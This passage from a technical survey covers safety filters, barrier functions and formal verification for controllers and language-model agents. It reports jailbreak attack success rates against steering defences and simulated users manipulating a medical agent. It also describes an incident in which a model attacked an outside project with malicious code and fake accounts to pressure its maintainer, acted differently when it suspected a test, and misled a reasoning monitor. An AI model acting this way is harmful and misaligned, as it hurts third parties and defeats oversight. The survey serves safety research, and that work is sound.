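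The proofs for the safety filters described earlier assume that the plant model is correct. To guard against a wrong model, the monitor can also compare each new state with the model's prediction. In the running example, it calculates x⁺ − (1.1x + 0.1u) and raises an alarm if the result is larger than the error the proof allows. Cao and Bansal's monitor for learned world models works similarly.

This check detects an error only after it has affected the state, so the system needs a safety margin large enough for at least one bad step. The backup controller must also work under conditions where the main controller fails. Suppose the growth factor in the running example is normally at most 1.2 but may suddenly rise to 1.3. The network's loop then becomes x⁺ = 1.1x, which is unstable. A backup controller u = −6x gives x⁺ = 0.7x, which is stable.

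If the network may act only while |x| ≤ 0.9, one step at the higher growth factor takes the state to 0.99 at most. The monitor detects the error, the backup takes over, and the state shrinks from then on. The combined system is therefore safe for growth factors up to 1.3, compared with 1.2 for the network alone, but it needs a motor strong enough for the backup's larger actions.

A good backup can be hard to find. For the dosing controller, stopping all further doses prevents an overdose under almost any model of the patient, but it leaves the infection untreated, so the system would also have to call a doctor.

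Aircraft already use run-time assurance. Since 2014, the US Air Force has flown F-16 fighters with an automatic system that compares the predicted flight path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. It protects against errors by the human pilot, whose behavior also cannot be verified.

The approach also suits the way aviation authorities assess software. Under the usual standard, DO-178C, developers trace each piece of code to a requirement, which they cannot do for the individual weights of a neural network. A monitor and a backup controller can be ordinary code that meets the standard. In 2017 the standards organisation ASTM International published F3269, a practice for limiting the behaviour of complex functions in this way, at first for unmanned aircraft. An aviation authority still has to approve the particular aircraft, even if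 its developers follow the practice.

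## Safety filters for language-model agents

A language model can also be the controller in a closed loop. It receives a text description of its situation and writes a reply, which software turns into an action such as a steering command or a click on a web page. If the plant is a machine with known equations of motion, the filters described so far work unchanged, because their proofs do not depend on the source of the proposed action. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes control barrier functions as the core mechanism for correcting a model's commands before they reach the machine.

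Many agents act on things that have no equations of motion, such as online shops, booking systems and conversations. For these agents, researchers have either learned a filter from data or written explicit rules into the agent's software tools. So far, only the explicit rules have provided any guarantees about deployed agents.

### Correcting an action instead of refusing it

Most guardrails for language models classify the model's output and block it if it looks harmful. But blocking isn't always safe. If an agent steering a car refuses to answer as the car approaches an obstacle, the car keeps going. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces ReGuard, a filter that replaces a dangerous action with a safer one.

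ReGuard applies the safety value function to agents that work through text. The state is a language model's encoding of all the text the agent has received and written. The margin measures the distance to failure in the world, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the user's budget minus the cost of the shopping cart. As in the least restrictive filter described earlier, a monitor accepts a proposed action if it estimates that the agent could still avoid failure afterwards. Otherwise, a fallback policy chooses the safest action.

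The shopping task shows why the monitor has to look several steps ahead. The cart must cost no more than $50 at checkout, and the agent can remove at most five items before then. Suppose the cart holds ten items priced at $20, $18, $15, $12, $10, $9, $8, $8, $7 and $6, or $113 in total. Removing the five most expensive leaves $38. An agent that begins with the two cheapest can still recover, because removing the three most expensive afterwards leaves $47. But if its third removal is an $8 item, the lowest total it can reach with its two remaining removals is $54, so it can no longer meet the limit.

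The monitor and the fallback policy are the same network, fine-tuned from the small open model Llama-3.2-1B. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score for how likely it is. Pandya and colleagues use reinforcement learning in a simulator, based on the discounted safety Bellman equation, to turn these scores into estimates of the closest approach to failure. The world changes only when the agent finishes its reply, so the discount applies between actions, not between the tokens of one reply. The fallback policy may choose only among tokens that the original model considers plausible, because training without this restriction tends to produce gibberish.

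### How well ReGuard works

In the driving test, a simulated car moves at constant speed along a track with two obstacles. At each step, a text prompt gives the car's position, its heading and the distances to the obstacles, and the model answers with a letter for right, straight or left. Each policy in the table controls the car for the whole run. A run fails if the car hits an obstacle or leaves the track.

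| Policy | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that receives the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B trained to copy that filter | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came fairly close to the filter that receives the true state, partly because the prompt contains the car's position and heading, which make up its full state. A web page usually reveals much less of the state behind it. The comparison with GPT-5 also favours ReGuard, which trained for 66 hours on a track with fixed obstacles, while GPT-5 had only the prompt. The fourth row is more informative because it uses the same small base model as ReGuard. In that comparison, learning from simulated crashes worked far better than learning from another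 model's judgments of what is safe.

The monitor errs mostly by accepting unsafe actions. It accepted 99% of proposed actions after which the fallback policy could keep the car safe. But it rejected only 56% of those after which the fallback policy failed, whereas a sound filter would reject all of them.

Pandya and colleagues then used the same filter, without retraining, to guard three Llama agents of different sizes. Each agent had a higher success rate with this filter than with any competing guardrail. One competitor, modelled on the output classifier Llama Guard, predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash, and stopped the run if so. This produced the fewest failures, but the agents reached the goal no more often than without a filter, and stopping the run has no equivalent for a car on a real road. Adding the fallback policy from the table's second row hardly helped,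 because the one-step monitor detected the danger only when it was too late to turn.

In the shopping test, ReGuard kept the cart within budget from seven of eight starting carts, the same number as GPT-4o and two more than the untrained Llama-3.2-1B.

In a third test, ReGuard advised a simulated human driver, played by another language model. Its interventions raised the success rate from 44.9% to 64.2% and cut the failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4%. When the simulated driver followed only advice that sounded urgent, the success rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard's prompt already contained the correct steering action, so this test mainly measured whether ReGuard could word the advice persuasively.

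Pandya and colleagues state that ReGuard has no formal guarantee, although statistical methods could bound its failure rate after training. Training also requires a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, which many agent tasks lack.

### Predicting offensive text from hidden states

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies reachability analysis directly to text generation, which unfolds step by step. For every token, each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers called the *hidden state*. The state of the system is z, the hidden state of the latest token at layer 20. The system fails when a separate classifier assigns the text a probability above 50% of being offensive.

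The value function V(z) is the smallest margin that will occur if nobody intervenes and the model always picks its most likely next token. It therefore predicts what the model will do, whereas the value functions for robots describe what the best possible control could achieve. A small network learns V from recorded responses.

On Llama2-7B, the monitor flagged 98.5% of the responses that turned out offensive and passed 75% of the harmless ones. About 14% of this model's responses on one test set were offensive, and at that rate roughly six in ten alarms would be false. Across the five models tested, the warning came an average of 7 to 10 tokens before the offensive text.

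When V falls to a chosen threshold, the filter tries small random changes to z and applies the one that gives the highest V. Karnik and Bansal tested this on prompts that led to offensive responses without the filter. Steering made 54% of the responses harmless on Falcon-7B, 67% on gpt-oss-20b and 85% on Qwen2-1.5B, while two earlier methods achieved between 12% and 48% across the five models. But the classifier that defined failure during training also graded these results, and the steered text sometimes stops making sense, as in a question about how you would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

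None of this is a proof, because V is a learned estimate and z leaves out most of the context. The next token depends on the whole text so far, so two texts with the same z can continue differently. The same problem arose in the running example when an encoder kept only |x|. Deployed models also usually pick tokens partly at random.

It is also uncertain whether hidden states reveal what an agent is about to do. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested three methods for detecting harmful text or tool use before the model generates it, including one in a scenario where the model could commit blackmail, and all three gave negative results. Their methods differed from Karnik and Bansal's, but the results are a reason not to assume that a monitor for offensive language would also predict a harmful tool call.

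### Steering text with barrier functions

A barrier function can also serve as the filter. In *CBF-LLM*, Miyaoka and Inoue (2024) added such a filter to Llama 3 and used a second language model to evaluate the text. The filter intervenes in the choice of tokens, so the original model needs no fine-tuning. Miyaoka and Inoue stress this advantage again in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025).

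Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, moved the barrier into the hidden states. They train networks to be non-negative on hidden states from safe responses and negative on those from harmful ones, and combine them into one barrier h. Nobody marks which words are harmful, so every token of a harmful response counts as unsafe. If h is negative while the model is writing, the filter replaces the hidden state's latest movement with the closest movement u that satisfies

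∇h(z)·u ≥ −αh(z).

This is the control barrier condition from earlier, and its closed-form solution takes 2.4 milliseconds per token.

The table shows how often attacks designed to elicit harmful responses succeeded. The nine known attacks also supplied training data, though with different harmful requests. The adaptive attack supplied no training data and optimises its prompts against the defended model.

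| Model | Nine known attacks: before, after | Adaptive attack: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5%, 0.0% | 70%, 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2%, 0.8% | 74%, 20% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1%, 1.3% | 72%, 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9%, 0.7% | 62%, 25% |

The filter nearly eliminated the known attacks but often failed against the adaptive one. On Qwen2-1.5B, strengthening the steering by raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 25% to 3%. But the model then refused 77% of harmless prompts, up from 29%, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 56% to 38%. Even at α = 0.01, its accuracy on school mathematics problems dropped from 25% to 13%, although the other three models lost little or nothing.

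Tran and colleagues prove that their correction satisfies the barrier condition if the hidden state moves exactly as the filter directs, so that ż = u. In a real model, the next hidden state also depends on the next token and all the earlier text. The theorem doesn't establish whether h correctly identifies harmful responses. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on h's accuracy and doesn't extend to the generated text.

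*RBCBF*, a method from 2026, can go back to an earlier point in the response and adjust the token probabilities from there, rather than correcting only the current token. It treats a harmful ending as the result of risk that built up during the response.

### A proof for an idealised transformer

Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, prove a more substantial theorem about the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They treat a transformer's layers as continuous time, so each token is a point that moves as it passes through the layers and influences the other tokens. The controller may change only the first token, while a classifier scores the toxicity of the last. They show that in this setting, any score function satisfying mild assumptions gives a control barrier function.

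*Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), a survey, describes this result as holding for almost every choice of the model's weights, but the underlying statement covers each state separately, as Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*. For any one state, the weights that give the first token too little influence are vanishingly rare, but they can differ from state to state. A particular model may therefore still have states in which the control doesn't work, so its developers would need to check the whole region where they want the guarantee.

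Singh and colleagues also strengthen the filter. Let h be the toxicity threshold minus the score, so that h ≥ 0 means acceptable text. An ordinary barrier lets h come arbitrarily close to zero. They instead use the function

V(h) = log(h / (h − ε)),

which grows without limit as h falls towards a chosen margin ε. If V can't become infinite, h can't reach ε. They prove that h never falls below its starting value or a target level h_c above ε, whichever is lower. The theorem requires a smooth classifier, unlimited control, continuous updates, a suitable starting state, and a trajectory that stays where the first token has enough influence.

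The simulation had two tokens and one attention head. With ε = 0.1, none of 150 runs crossed the toxicity threshold, and the median closest approach was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier. The filter needed about 56 times as much control effort. In 1.3% of runs, h still fell below ε, which the theorem rules out under continuous updates. Singh and colleagues consider the simulation's discrete control updates a plausible cause. They make no claims about deployed language models, which have discrete layers and choose tokens by sampling.

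### Rules on tool calls

An agent that acts through software can do only what its tools permit, so a programmer can build safety checks into the tools. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, call such checks *symbolic guardrails*. For an airline's customer service agent, the cancellation tool can reject any call if the ticket belongs to somebody else or the flight has already departed. Other checks block every tool until the user has logged in, or use fixed code rather than the model to ask the user for confirmation.

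These checks guarantee the rules they express. If no accepted call can break a rule, the rule still holds after any number of calls, by the same induction used for barrier certificates. The proof assumes that the checking code and the data it uses are correct, and that no unchecked route leads to the same database.

One line of code would also prevent overspending in ReGuard's shopping test, by rejecting any checkout above $50. If the agent had already wasted its five removals, the user would be left without an order, but nobody would lose money because a rejected call leaves the account unchanged. Rejecting commands does not protect a car in the same way, because the car keeps moving.

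To find out how many requirements such checks can cover, Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents. Of these, 61% have no rules, and 24% have only goals such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Only seven have rules precise enough to verify, and none of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents has such rules for the agent as a whole.

They then analysed three specialised agents. Symbolic checks could enforce 42 of 51 requirements for the airline agent, 17 of 18 for an in-car assistant and 34 of 57 for a medical records assistant, which is 74% overall. The medical benchmark had no safety policy, so they generated one with language models. Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 need only simple checks, mostly comparisons between a call and the database. The other five require tracking the flow of information or the order of calls, which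 the tools can do with temporal-logic rules like those of a shield.

The next table shows results with and without the checks for agents that had the full policy in their instructions. A violation here means breaking a rule that the checks can enforce.

| Agent | Model | Tasks with a violation, no checks | Task success: no checks, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36%, 48% |
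| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68%, 70% |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59%, 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59%, 67% |

When simulated users tried to manipulate the medical agent, violations rose to 62%, and to 78% if the agent wrote its own database requests instead of using specific tools. With the checks, there are zero violations by construction. Newer models than GPT-5 may break the rules less often, but this guarantee doesn't depend on the model. It covers only the rules that somebody has programmed. The medical agent's checks left out ten enforceable rules, such as the correct dosage units for each drug, because they required medical expertise.

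The checks didn't reduce task success in any of these tests. The improvements are statistically significant for the in-car and medical agents but not for the airline agent, where GPT-5 completed one more of the 50 tasks with the checks than without them. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error message from a rejected call helps the agent find an acceptable alternative when it would otherwise have finished with the wrong result.

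The remaining 26% of requirements concern matters such as tone, made-up information, the order of a conversation, and judgement. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code could enforce a rule that blocks the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation", but a customer who writes "I want my money back" would then get nothing.

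## Whether the guarantees can extend to general agents

Rules on tool calls can guarantee what happens in an airline's database, but a general agent also browses the web, writes code and deals with people. Whether a proof can cover those activities depends on how well they meet the conditions that earlier proofs relied on.

### What the proofs have needed

Every proof so far has needed a state, a model of how the state changes, a precise definition of failure, and a limit on the disturbances or at least a probability distribution for them. A safety filter also needs a safe action in every state it allows. A car that follows another on a motorway meets all these conditions, and its safe action is to brake. The next example is an agent that looks after a small company's software and answers its customers' emails.

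The state has to contain everything that affects what happens next. This includes the files on a company's computers, which software can read exactly. But the effect of an email also depends on what the recipient knows and wants, which the agent can't see. Two situations can therefore look identical in the agent's records and still call for different actions, a problem that latent safety filters also have.

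For software, a model of how the state changes takes almost no work to obtain, because a program's code defines what it does. But a website's owner can redesign it overnight, and no equation predicts how an angry customer will reply.

Definitions of failure vary just as much in precision. "Never delete a file outside the project folder" is as exact as a minimum gap between cars, but "Never mislead a customer" is inexact because even a true statement can mislead someone who lacks the context.

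Engineers can assume a maximum wind speed, but a web page can contain any text, including instructions an attacker wrote to hijack the agent. A sound proof has to cover every possible text, which is feasible when the safety rule being proved doesn't depend on the text. For example, a payment tool that rejects transfers above £500 will do so whatever the agent has read.

The agent's safe action can usually be to stop, and often that does no harm. ReGuard exists because stopping doesn't help a moving car, and the same can be true of office work. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new server may leave doctors without them. Stopping also can't undo an irreversible action, such as publishing a customer's password.

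The conditions therefore hold best where the agent acts on software with exact rules, and worst where the outcome depends on people.

### The case for extending the guarantees

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A *Guaranteed Safe AI* system has a quantitative safety guarantee based on a *world model*, a *safety specification* and a *verifier*. The world model describes how the system's surroundings respond to it, the specification defines acceptable outcomes, and the verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. In control terms, the world model is the plant with its disturbances, and the specification defines the unsafe set. The guarantee can be a proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, though the definition also allows some weaker assurances.

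The world model must cover all future effects that matter to the specification, over-approximating them where feasible, but it can leave out the rest of the world. This makes many open settings easier to model. Suppose an agent must never spend more than £500 a day. The model needs to represent only the day's total and the payment tool, and can treat every customer, website and attacker as a source of arbitrary messages. If the tool rejects any payment that would take the day's total above £500, no sequence of messages can make the agent exceed the limit.

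As with the safety filters described earlier, this proof does not depend on the agent's internals, so it holds however large language models become.

Writing proofs is also becoming less of an obstacle, because AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs. AI can also help to make systems easier to verify. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a neural network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted the network's algorithm as Python code, and a proof in the verification language Dafny showed that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. The speaker calls this a toy example, but concludes that quantitative safety bounds are feasible enough for the law to require them of artificial general intelligence, as it does of new drugs.

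### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, set out to build such a system in its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's first thesis, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), proposed a *gatekeeper*, an AI system that lets an autonomous agent operate only within agreed limits. The workflow had three parts:

1. AI models help human experts to build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and to define safety in it.
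2. AI models search for a proof that the agent keeps the probability of harm below a limit, and a formally verified checker examines the result.
3. A training loop turns a powerful general model into a network that is easier to verify.

The third part goes further than a filter because it involves proofs about the agent's own network. The programme aimed to demonstrate the workflow in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials. Dalrymple also hoped that success would persuade countries to agree to use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. Under the thesis's assumptions, such an agreement would be rational if the work takes less than 15 years and meanwhile yields more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI.

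In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper workflow. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than expected, so many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive soon without ARIA's help. Dalrymple had also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected. ARIA instead expanded its work on a general toolkit for mathematical models and proofs.

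In the second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann writes that £18 million was moved to the toolkit, and that the programme changed direction partly because timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by letting fleets of AI agents produce software, hardware designs and control systems with proofs of correctness. Ammann wants a small human team to be able to direct and audit a much larger fleet.

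The initial focus is cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the internet instead of dedicated wires. A decade earlier, a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, had shown that formal verification can make software meaningfully more secure. ARIA hopes that AI will make the process faster and cheaper.

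With this change, most of the proofs are about programs with an exact state and exact rules, such as a firewall, rather than about an agent's effects on the world, which a gatekeeper has to bound. The intentions of the agent that wrote the firewall matter much less, provided that the specification is right and the company installs the program that the proof describes.

The original aim remains in the second thesis, which still includes autonomous control of critical systems and lists barrier functions and reach-avoid supermartingales among the certificates the toolkit should support. ARIA changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, not because an attempt to build a gatekeeper had failed, so the decision is only weak evidence about whether a gatekeeper could work.

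### Is there an adequate model of people and societies?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof covered bugs in the program, not the landing. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes about a fifth of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

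Biology and society are much harder to model than a landing. In 2022, a leading simulation of a single minimal cell covered 20 minutes of its life. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a body of some 36 trillion cells for years, starting from measurements that nobody can make. *Formal Verification is Overrated* likewise describes proofs about the effects of DNA as far beyond the state of the art. For misinformation, it isn't even clear whom to model, because a chatbot's answer may end up in a private email or a political speech.

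A reader objected in reply to Dickson that advocates have proposed narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a proof needs a precise description of the forbidden sequences and a model of the machine, but no simulation of a human body. It would not cover a dangerous virus left out of that description.

The reply works when the harm has to pass through a channel that the developer controls, such as a synthesiser or a payment tool, but not when the harm depends on what people do with the agent's output. A proof can still over-approximate people's behaviour by assuming that they might do anything, but then every answer might lead to harm, and the only filter that can be proved safe is one that blocks all answers.

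Uncertainty about the model also limits the strength of the guarantee. If a proof bounds the probability of harm by ε, and the world model is wrong with probability δ, the total probability of harm can be as high as

ε + δ.

If experts are 99% confident in a model, the probability δ that it is wrong is 1%, so a one-in-a-million bound on failure under that model guarantees only a bound of about 1% in the real world. The scheme by Dalrymple and colleagues allows sets of world models, which can reduce δ if the bound holds under every model in the set. But a larger set usually makes the proof harder and the filter stricter.

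### Can anyone specify the harm?

Many harms have no agreed definition. Developers can usually write a narrower rule, but an agent may obey it and still cause the harm. For example, an agent that may pay only accounts on an approved list could persuade an employee to add a fraudulent account, and every payment would still obey the rule. A second rule could stop the agent from discussing the list with employees, but it would also block honest requests to add a new supplier.

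ARIA is funding work on this problem. Ammann wants tools that help people express their goals and find hidden assumptions, and methods for combining the preferences of groups that disagree about acceptable risk. One proposed form of specification limits the probability of harm relative to what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This avoids blaming the agent for harm it didn't cause, but it also requires a model of what would happen without the agent.

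Such tools may produce better specifications, but a proof checker cannot check whether a specification captures what people meant. As AI takes over the search for proofs, more of the remaining risk lies in the specifications and assumptions. Under ARIA's second thesis, human review therefore focuses mainly on these.

### What if other agents adapt?

Fraudsters and hostile AI agents, unlike wind, change their behaviour to defeat a controller. This undermines guarantees that rely on a fixed probability distribution. A component that fails on one random input in a million is very reliable when inputs are random, but an adversary who finds that input can make it fail every time.

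The reply is to prove safety against every possible opponent, as Hamilton–Jacobi reachability does for a pursuing aircraft. The proof requires a limit on what the opponent can do, but not a model of its strategy. Physics sets that limit for an aircraft, but for an attacker on the internet it depends on which computers are secure, and a single unknown flaw can invalidate the limit.

Agents that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. Suppose two agents share an account containing £100, and each has a filter that blocks overdrafts. Both filters read the balance, both approve a payment of £60, and the account ends up £20 overdrawn. The proof that each filter prevents overdrafts assumed that the balance wouldn't change between the check and the payment. A bank can enforce this assumption by processing one payment at a time, but nobody can do the same for everything that agents do on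 the internet.

Some advocates see capable adversaries as a reason to pursue proofs. Dickson criticises Steve Omohundro's work with Max Tegmark, and Omohundro replied in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He agrees with most of Dickson's specific points but draws different conclusions, because he thinks the coming decade will probably bring both much more powerful adversaries and AI systems that are much better at mathematics. Stronger adversaries make guarantees more valuable, and AI that is better at mathematics makes them easier to obtain, but neither supplies a missing world model.

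### Can the computation scale?

Most of the neural certificates described earlier are for systems with about ten state variables or fewer. Describing an agent's surroundings with only 1,000 yes-or-no facts gives 2^1000 possible states, far too many to check one by one.

But a proof doesn't have to check each state individually. The spending rule above involves only two numbers, no matter how many other facts there are. Engineers can also design a system so that its important properties depend on small parts with simple interfaces, then prove the properties of each part separately. Chip designers do this for small units, though they still rely on simulation for the complete chip.

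For neural controllers, Ammann proposes using AI agents to search for certificates like those described earlier. This should make more proofs feasible, but the worst-case hardness results still apply, so some true properties may have no proof that anyone can find in time.

Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would help with proving, but expected major help with modelling to come only from superintelligence, if at all. Progress since then has weakened the objection that proving takes too much effort. It has weakened the objection about modelling less, because showing that a model matches the world requires observations, whereas a program can check a proof without them.

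Even with a finished proof, users need a way to check that it describes the system they are using. Someone talking to a chatbot over the internet can't tell which model is answering. Ammann treats this as an open problem and points to cryptographic methods that might help, including zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a fact about its system without revealing the system.

### Proofs compared with evidence from behaviour

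In most safety work on general agents, testers instead observe what an agent does, read its reasoning, ask it questions, and infer what it would do in other situations. This method needs no world model and works in open settings, but the inference can be wrong.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 when the model attacked a real software project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how often they would attack outsiders.

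| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when the model did not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
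| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked difficult. It might go ahead if the attack were easier.

The low rates of the newer Anthropic models are also hard to interpret, because these models considered much more often than Mythos 5 that they might be in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. If a model suspects such a test in 90% of runs and never attacks in those, an overall attack rate of 1% means that it attacks in 10% of the other runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement is real. Anthropic's assessment of its own cybersecurity incidents provides some evidence that part of it is, since it found that the biased reasoning behind such behaviour had decreased across the company's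 production models over time.

Awareness can also distort results in the other direction. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it may have attacked more readily than it would on the real internet.

Asking the model directly was no more reliable. In a reconstruction of the original incident, the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 then usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked in every run when it resumed the task. Five other models showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, although for some it depended on how the question was worded.

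Reading the model's reasoning also has limits. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, even though many human programmers use such files. A monitor that accepts this reasoning will classify the attack as legitimate. For this reason, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the behaviour in a separate incident at the company.

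A proof about the test environment avoids all these questions. If a verified firewall lets the agent reach only the test machines, the attack fails whether the agent is malicious, mistaken or convinced that everything is simulated. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) also calls for test environments that prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

But a programming agent in ordinary use often has to contribute code to other people's projects. A firewall that allows this also allows malicious contributions, and nobody has a complete specification that distinguishes malicious contributions from honest ones. Behavioural tests can still measure how often an agent attempts an attack, but like simulations of a controller, they provide better evidence of danger than of safety. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important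 evidence of a problem, even if the model's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated.
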